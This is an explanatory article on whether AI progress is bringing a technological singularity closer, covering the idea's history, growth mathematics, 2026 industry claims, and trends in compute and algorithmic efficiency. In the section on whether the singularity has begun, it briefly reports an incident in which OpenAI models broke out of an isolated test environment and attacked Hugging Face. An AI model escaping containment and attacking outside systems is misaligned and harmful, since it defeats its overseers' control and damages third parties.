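# Measuring AI progress over decades, and whether it brings a technological singularity closer

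## What is a technological singularity, and what would bring it closer?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. Most versions of the idea depend on artificial intelligence (AI), because once machines can design machines, each generation might build a better one in less time than the last took. The idea dates from the 1950s and for most of its history interested mainly mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. In 2026 the heads of several large AI companies said publicly that the singularity had begun or was close. Whether they are right depends partly on the definition used, and definitions vary considerably.

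### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by growing without limit. The function 1/x does this as x falls towards zero.

The word "singularity" entered the history of technology through a sentence in Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

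In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument depends heavily on the word "every", because a machine that beat people at most things but not at machine design would not start an explosion. Good also didn't show that each improvement would come faster than the last, and most of the disagreement is still about that step.

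In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, by one of four routes: intelligent computers, large computer networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Such minds would speed up progress and create still more intelligent minds even sooner. He called the event a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded". He considered superhuman intelligence its essence, and thought that without it, the progress von Neumann had in mind would end in a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. If the singularity never came, he expected hardware to stop improving on its usual curve in the early 2000s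 because engineers could not automate its increasingly complex design. The world would then have very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a period, not a point, when change is so rapid and its effects so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected people to merge with their technology along the way. He wrote that growth rates would remain finite and would look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

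### Three claims that the word runs together

These texts include the claims that technological change accelerates, that a point comes beyond which prediction fails, and that machines improve themselves in a loop. Each can be true without the others, but people who argue about the singularity often defend one with evidence for another.

Change can accelerate and still be predictable. Kurzweil forecast that by the end of this century the non-biological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human mind, so he had not yet reached the limit on prediction that Vinge described. Prediction can also fail without acceleration, as it does at the outbreak of a war. And a loop of improvement can run for a very long time without exploding. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, points out in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman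 claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people have used tools to make better tools since the flint and iron ages. Programmers have long used compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a machine, to build better compilers without setting off an explosion.

Whether a loop of self-improvement becomes an explosion depends on how quickly each round follows the one before, which determines the shape of growth.

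### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let x be some measure of technological ability and t be time. Exponential growth obeys

dx/dt = kx

where k is a constant. The larger x is, the faster it grows, but always in the same proportion. Starting from x0, the solution is x = x0 · exp(kt), which doubles every 0.69/k units of time for as long as the rule holds. It becomes enormous and never becomes infinite. Nor does it have a special moment. Kurzweil wrote of the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend takes off, but anyone can move the knee by stretching the vertical axis of the graph. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science much the same: from any place on an exponential curve the road ahead looks impossibly steep and the road behind looks flat, so the feeling of standing at a critical point is no evidence of one.

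Hyperbolic growth needs one small change:

dx/dt = kx^(1+e)

Here e is any positive number, however small (it has nothing to do with the base of natural logarithms). The proportional growth rate is now kx^e, which rises as x rises. The solution is x = (x0^(−e) − ekt)^(−1/e). The bracket falls to zero at

t = 1/(e k x0^e)

and at that date the formula gives infinity. This is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. When e = 1, x is proportional to one divided by the time remaining, which is the 1/x curve again.

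A worked example makes the difference easier to feel. Suppose the first doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before: 1 year, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. The sum of that infinite series is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into ten years, ten times the length of the first. (In the formula, this is the case e ≈ 0.15.)

| Doublings | Total growth | Years, if every doubling takes one year | Years, if each doubling takes 10% less time |
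|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | about a thousandfold | 10 | 6.5 |
| 20 | about a millionfold | 20 | 8.8 |
| 30 | about a billionfold | 30 | 9.6 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | 10 |

Shrinking doubling times are necessary for this result, but they do not guarantee it. Kurzweil proposed that information technology follows "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Doubling times shrink on that curve too, but more slowly. The hundredth doubling takes roughly a hundredth of some fixed time, and the thousandth roughly a thousandth. These times add up without limit, so the curve stays finite at every date. Kurzweil was right that his growth rates stay finite, but the 1/x graph he printed to explain the word "singularity" shows a different curve from the one he proposed.

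No physical quantity becomes infinite. A real process that followed the hyperbolic formula for a while would run short of energy, materials, chips or time for experiments, and would slow down before the date at which the formula reaches infinity. That date is therefore of little use as a forecast. How far the acceleration runs before something stops it matters more. If the limit in the example comes after five doublings, a 32-fold gain arrives in 4.1 years instead of 5, a difference that most people would not notice and noisy data could easily hide. If the limit comes after 30 doublings, a billionfold gain arrives in under 10 years instead of 30.

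### What "closer" can mean

The simplest sense of "closer" is closer in time. If a singularity will happen on a fixed date, it gets one day closer every day, as an eclipse does, regardless of any measurement of AI.

A singularity is also closer if its estimated date has moved earlier. A forecaster who moves an estimate from 2060 to 2045 has learned something, or believes they have. The passage of time is not enough, because an estimate that is always twenty years away never gets nearer. Vinge noted a critic's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promise for thirty years, and he gave a fixed range of dates, 2005 to 2030, so that he could not keep postponing his forecast.

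The remaining sense is a change in the kind of growth, from constant doubling times to shrinking ones. Evidence can settle whether this is happening, as it can settle whether an estimated date should move, but the date can move without a change in the kind of growth. Suppose the doubling time of some AI ability falls from eight months to four and then stays at four. Any threshold that depends on that ability will arrive sooner, so the estimated date moves, but growth is still exponential, just faster. Only a doubling time that keeps falling would point towards an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems, each in less time than the last.

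### Has it already begun?

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity", according to LaPresse (2026). He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, and cited exponential growth driven by algorithms, chips and data. In May Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at the close of Google's developer conference that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". In July Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk repeated his claim online the same week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, connects both July remarks with an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

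The three men do not mean the same thing by "singularity". Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that to him it means "the era that we're in". Under that definition, the claim is true whatever happens. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, calls Altman's remark a claim about a word more than about any new capability, which seems fair. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, considered several definitions and concluded that current AI meets none of them.

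In their original form, the definitions support Marcus. Musk describes exponential growth, which never reaches a singularity. Von Neumann's definition requires that human affairs no longer continue as before, but Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Altman as expecting the change to begin while people stay in control and daily life still seems normal. Kurzweil's definition conflicts less with Hassabis's view but gives it little support, because Kurzweil wrote that humanity was in the early stages of the transition in 2005.

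Vinge's test for a singularity is superhuman intelligence. Musk has said that AI is "already superhuman at many things", and his claim is defensible in mathematics and programming. Seth replies that excelling at many things is not enough to count as superhuman intelligence, and he rates current systems poorly on common sense and on work in the physical world. Hassabis implicitly agrees with Seth, since in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) he put artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, up to four years away. By making this forecast, he also shows that he has not discarded his models.

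The claims about Good's loop come closest to the facts. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in August people in the industry still chose research goals, checked results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. AI was helping to build better AI, so recursive self-improvement in the broad sense was under way, with people involved throughout. Altman's essay of June 2025 was more careful than his podcast remark. Shivam quotes it as describing a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishing this from an AI that rewrites its own code without help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most reasoned case. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that he said the singularity "is here" in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International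 Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He based this on a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these allow more capable AI. But he expected science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years", so the acceleration that would make his loop an explosion was still a forecast.

The Hugging Face incident was a serious failure of control, but it had no bearing on whether AI was improving itself at a growing rate. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were pursuing a task people had set them and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

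Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) supports a more generous reading. It allows for a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose exact beginning and end people may dispute. In remarks collected in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares it to falling into a black hole, where the traveller glides over the event horizon and everything seems the same as before. If the transition happens this way, ordinary life in 2026 neither refutes nor supports Musk or Altman, because it would look the same if no singularity were coming. Checking whether doubling times are shrinking could tell the two cases apart, but that requires choosing an x and counting it.

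### What researchers count

The easiest candidate to count is compute, the amount of calculation used. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the calculation used to make a model, by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data. Inference compute is the calculation used to run the finished model. It grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each question.

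Better methods can substitute for more hardware. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so halving the compute needed doubles the efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory has four times the hardware and three times the efficiency, it has twelve times the effective compute.

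All of these measure the inputs to AI. To measure the results, researchers mostly score AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A score that cannot pass 100% cannot keep doubling, so even a well-made benchmark cannot show on its own whether the ability it tests is growing exponentially or hyperbolically.

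## How much has computing power grown?

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared the computing power of clerks, adding machines and computers from 1850 to 2006 on a single scale. One unit is the speed of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Commercial calculators before the Second World War did little except add, so he compared their addition times. In a test that the manufacturer Burroughs published in 1909, a clerk with an adding machine took a minute and a half to do sums that took nine minutes by hand. For computers of the 1940s to the 1970s, Nordhaus used a formula that also accounts for memory and the speed of input and output. He scored later machines on standard sets of programs, which included chess and image recognition.

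The index of computing power links a series of different measures, so errors can build up over its range, which spans a factor of more than a trillion. To check it, Nordhaus had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary personal computer. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this test, and 410 billion times by the index. The two results agree well, but the test covers only tasks that a clerk could also do. Figures for machines from before 1945 are much rougher, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three.

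By 2006 computers were about 2 trillion times as fast as a person, and the real cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of 7 trillion. Nearly all of this came after the Second World War. The best machines of the 1930s were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and progress until then had been around 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy. The data best fit an acceleration starting in 1944, although they can't distinguish that year from the years around it. The table converts Nordhaus's rates for later periods into the time it took for the cost of computation to halve.

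| Period | Time for the cost to halve | Fall in cost over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 18 months | 90-fold |
| 1955–65 | 20 months | 70-fold |
| 1965–75 | 23 months | 40-fold |
| 1975–85 | 39 months | 9-fold |
| 1985–95 | 11 months | 1,700-fold |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months | 440-fold |

Growth in computing power sped up twice, in the mid-1940s and the mid-1980s, and slowed after each jump. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period between them. This is not the pattern of an intelligence explosion, in which doubling times would shrink steadily. Comparing two longer periods does show some acceleration, since the cost of computing halved about every 22 months from 1945 to 1980 and about every 13 months afterwards. But two jumps in sixty years are too few to establish a trend toward faster growth.

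### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors per square inch of chip had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit, and he expected this to continue. A decade later he thought the pace had slowed, and by Nordhaus's account he forecast a doubling every 18 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives Moore's law as a doubling roughly every two years, which fits the record better. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* reports 2,300 transistors on the first logic chip in 1971 and 42 million on the Pentium 4 in 2000, or about one doubling every two years.

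Moore's law is an observation about how densely manufacturers can pack transistors, though people often use it as shorthand for computing speed and price. Computing costs had been falling fast for twenty years before Moore wrote, and from 1982 to 2001 computer performance grew 18% a year faster than his law implied.

For AI, calculation per dollar is the more useful measure. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. That is a doubling every 21 months, slower than Nordhaus's rates for 1985 to 2006 and close to those for the two decades after the war. The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI also calculates that Nvidia's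 GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, a 37-fold gain per dollar.

### How much compute goes into training AI

Developers often keep their training compute to themselves, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways of doing so. The first is to count operations. A neural network consists largely of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. To process one example, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much calculation again, which multiplies the total by three. Therefore

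training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples

where an example counts again each time the network sees it. For a language model, an example is a token, meaning a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The second method works from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

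Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, usually 30–50% in large runs. Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training took about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. It did not disclose the utilisation. Assuming 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, while assuming 50% gives 1.35 × 10^22. An uncertainty of that size hardly affects a trend measured over seventy years, but it can matter a great deal for claims that growth changed last year.

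Sevilla and colleagues applied these methods to 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (plausible range 17 to 29), roughly in line with Moore's law. After 2010, as deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) spread, it doubled about every six months. The team also saw a separate group of very large models, built by rich companies from late 2015 onward. Training compute for this group started about a hundred times above the rest and doubled every ten months. The team was not confident that the group was distinct, and because it contains only 16 models, its slower growth may be noise.

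Earlier estimates show that a short data series can easily mislead. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years. Much of the disagreement comes from the Go-playing AlphaGo programs of 2016 and 2017, which used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Epoch AI found that including two of them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

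Several members of the 2022 team went on to found Epoch AI, which has continued the series. It now estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. For AI models generally, it estimates growth of 4.4× a year since 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. Training compute therefore shifted to faster exponential growth around 2010 and has kept a fairly steady pace since.

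The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. If fivefold annual growth continued, some company should have finished a run about five times larger by then, but companies disclose too little for outsiders to confirm this.

Data centres are harder to hide, since analysts can estimate their size from satellite images and building permits. Their computing capacity is usually measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The largest site had the capacity of about 100,000 H100s in September 2024. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the capacity of 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest known site has grown 3.3× a year, though the result ranged from 2.3×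 to 5.1× when it added realistic errors to its data. It doesn't expect a much larger site until the second half of 2027, but then expects growth to return to the trend as Meta's Hyperion reaches 3.7 million by January 2028.

A data centre need not devote all its capacity to one training run, but its size shows how large a run is physically possible. At 30% utilisation, all of Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about a week. In 100 days it could complete a run about 15 times larger, enough to sustain fivefold annual growth until early 2027.

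### Where the growth comes from

The compute used in a training run is the value of the hardware, times the calculations per second that each dollar of hardware buys, times the length of the run. Utilisation is a fourth factor, but it has risen too slowly to matter much. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Combining this with the 5× for training compute and the 1.49× for chips gives the following breakdown. The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply.

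| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the hardware in use | 2.4× | 54% |
| Calculation per dollar of hardware | 1.49× | 25% |
| Training time | 1.4× | 21% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

The 2.4× figure comes from dividing 5 by the other two factors, and the chip figure covers a shorter period than the rest. Training costs can be used to check the result. Analysts usually estimate the cost of a run by multiplying the hours it uses its chips by an hourly rate based on the chips' purchase price. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses this method and adds 23% for networking, plus the cost of energy. This cost rises with both the amount of hardware and the length of the run, so it should grow by about 3.4× a year (2.4 × 1.4). Epoch AI's own estimate is 3.5×.

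About three-quarters of the growth therefore comes from paying for more hardware and using it for longer. Epoch AI found a similar split when it broke the growth down into physical factors. Since 2018, the number of chips per run had grown by 1.69× a year, training time by 1.53× and the speed of each chip by 1.41×.

Spending cannot grow like this for decades. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If that sum grew 2.4× a year, it would exceed world output in under six years. Even at 70% a year, the recent pace of the big cloud companies, it would do so in about ten.

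### The limits expected by 2030

Training time will probably stop growing first. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts a very long run risks losing to a rival who starts later with better ones. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that the largest will reach this length around 2027, give or take two years. Without longer runs, growth will slow from 5× a year to 3.6× unless developers make up the difference by adding chips faster.

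The next limit is the companies' share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4× a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI can grow faster than the total because it and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of it at the end of that year. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the two companies kept growing at 4× a year and the world at 3×, they would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips, and continuing at 4× would require world investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

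Epoch AI reports that growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has slowed from about 6× a year in 2023 to about 2.5× a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between generations of chips.

Others expect the trends to last through the decade. Epoch AI's dashboard describes growth in training compute and costs as "set to continue through 2030", and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, consider it possible that the present pace of AI development will meet no major obstacle before then. Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, five years of fivefold annual growth would bring the largest training run to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. If growth instead fell to 2.5× a year from mid-2027, the largest run in 2030 would be about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The gap is a factor of eight,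 or about fifteen months of growth at the faster rate, so the two expectations differ only modestly for 2030, though the difference grows quickly after that.

Power would be the most visible constraint on the faster path. The larger run would need the equivalent of over 110 million H100s to finish in nine months at 30% utilisation, more than five times all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. At that time, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. If energy efficiency improves by a third each year, as OpenAI's recent growth implies, the run would draw about 35 gigawatts. The largest sites of 2026 draw just under one gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts all the world's AI computing in the tens of gigawatts. A developer would almost certainly have to link many sites together, which so far has worked only at a smaller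 scale. The slower path looks much easier because it needs only four to five gigawatts. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and OpenAI forecasts that it will have more than ten gigawatts in 2027.

Chip supply could also limit growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the two. Producers can sometimes relieve such shortages quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the Google-designed AI chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Money looks like a tighter constraint. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would need reserves or outside finance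 to keep expanding.

Forecasts of a slowdown have been premature before. Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, and in 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser judged the trend unsustainable and thought a slowdown might already have begun, but training compute has continued to grow about fivefold a year. The case for a slowdown based on spending limits is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a guess about engineering. If budgets and training times both stopped growing, better chips alone would double training compute every 21 months, which is the pace Sevilla and colleagues found for the years before 2010.

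### What compute measures

Training compute covers only the run that produces the finished model, so it is an incomplete measure of the computing power that goes into AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, these runs account for a minority of what companies spend on compute for research and development. The rest goes to other work, such as experiments, which may matter more if AI systems take over the research.

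Within one family of methods, models that use more compute usually perform better. This makes compute a useful proxy for capability, and as Epoch AI notes, the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But compute alone does not show what a model can do. Genewein and colleagues consider compute easier to forecast than the capabilities it will produce. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier, although GPT-3 could write essays and AlphaGo Zero could only play Go.

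## How much less computing do better algorithms need?

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in ability, partly because the methods for building them improve. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025 took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, yet it does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay from February 2026, Anson Ho converts this gap into an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

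There are two ways to measure such a gain. One can hold the compute fixed and see how much the score rises, or hold the score fixed and see how much less compute a newer method needs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect the two with a formula:

C = k · ln F + b

Here C is a model's score on an index of ability, F is its training compute, k is a constant that determines how much the score rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If better methods raise b by Δb, a model scores Δb higher with the same compute, or needs exp(Δb/k) times less compute to reach the same score. Most researchers report the saving in compute because they can multiply it by the growth in hardware, whereas the size of a point on an index is arbitrary.

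### Chess programs and solvers

Computer scientists measured such gains long before language models existed. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) looked at logic problems, games (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware, or a third to a half of the total. The data were noisy, but most improvements were small and progress looked fairly smooth over several years.

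Chess allows a cleaner test, because a modern program can run on an old machine. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The blogger hippke estimated in *Measuring Hardware Overhang* (2020) that the modern program Stockfish would reach the same level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Newer algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given strength by a factor of about a hundred.

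The longest careful record comes from linear programming, which finds the best plan under given limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. Integer programming is a harder version in which some answers must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby, who wrote one of the main commercial solvers, compared linear programming codes from 1988 to 2004. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) covered both kinds of problem. The shares in the table use logarithms.

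| Problem | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1988–2004 | 1,600× | 3,300× | 52% |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | 42% |
| Integer programming | 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | 57% |

Algorithms for linear programming improved by about 66% a year in the earlier period and only 12% a year in the later one, so efficiency gains can slow down as a field matures. But the later figure is probably too low, because current solvers finish many problems in seconds that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time, and no one can calculate a speed-up for those problems. The same difficulty affects measurements of AI.

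### Neural networks up to 2023

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown counted the operations needed to train later networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Moore's law would have cut the cost of computing only 11-fold over the same years.

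A single accuracy target misses improvements that matter only at higher accuracy. In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model to many image-recognition networks to estimate the saving at any accuracy. They found that the compute needed halved every nine months. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the 95% interval for that estimate as four to 25 months, and Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well within it. Tadepalli treats the rate of efficiency gains as the largest unknown in deciding whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

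Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did the same for text in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They measured how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which most later writers round to a 3× reduction a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

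This became the standard figure, but the statistical model behind it assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if all developers had equally good methods at any moment. Ho concedes in his essay that this is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this error, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate, and Ho calls the rebuttal potentially devastating. A recalculation with newer data kept the central estimate at 3× but widened the 95% interval to 1.5–64×.

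Fixed targets avoid this problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model counterpart to the AlexNet test. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5× a year.

### Estimates since 2023

The *Rosetta Stone* estimate uses one index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The effect of computing on this score, k, is hard to estimate because the largest models usually also have the newest methods, so their high scores could come from size or methods. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from families of models that share one training method and differ mainly in size. They had enough data for three families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b, the part of the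 score due to better algorithms, rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate is 5× for the first Llama family, 4× for Llama 2 and 20× for Llama 3.1. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1× to 50×. The team could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much and trusts that result less. The 6× estimate is fragile because it rests on twelve models from one company.

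The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, used a simpler measure. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the minimum compute needed to match a score falls once some model has reached it. The data cover models from 2023 to 2025, scored on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The paper fits a separate line for each score level and then combines the slopes. The median slope is 16× a year. An average weighted toward the levels the author trusted more is 57×, which he rounds to 60×. His own overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2–200×.

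A comparison of two Alibaba models gives the estimate some independent support. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

For users, the cost of running a finished model matters more than the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching a given score fell 5–10× a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. The study controlled for competition by using only open models, which many companies can offer, and then removed the fall in hardware prices. This left an algorithmic gain of about 3× a year.

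Other estimates of how fast prices are falling are much higher. Tadepalli cites declines of 9× to 900× a year, and an appendix to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* quotes OpenAI's estimate of 40×. The appendix also calculates a fall of about 82× in the price per token, but newer models often write far more tokens before they answer, so the total price of an answer falls more slowly. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best models rises 3–18× a year, because they are larger and reason for longer.

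| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training compute for image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute for language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to match GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | – |
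| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed score on an index | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Least training compute to match an earlier model | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running open models at a fixed score, without hardware gains | 3× | 1.5–7× |

### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the spread is noise. In the MIRI data, the annual gain is 9× for models that score at least 20 on the index, 210× for those that score at least 25, 30,000× at 45 and 2× at 50. Each estimate is based on only two to eight models, so one unusual model can change the result greatly. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to pass 45. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, but algorithms had not become ten times better in that week. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the training compute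 a month after Grok 4's release. At that pace, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

Critics suspected that the whole MIRI result came from wasteful models like Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another such model, lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× but left the median at 16×. Outliers therefore explain part of the gap between 16× and 60×, but very little of the gap between 3× and 16×.

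Much of that second gap comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This is usually counted as a 33-fold gain, but that count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and a company with no teacher to copy saves nothing. MIRI includes distilled models because it asks how soon others can catch up, and followers do have teachers. Ho and colleagues exclude the distilled models they can identify because they want to know what a leading developer gains from better methods. Their approach is the right one for judging whether progress at the frontier is speeding up, so that calculation should not use the 16–60× figure.

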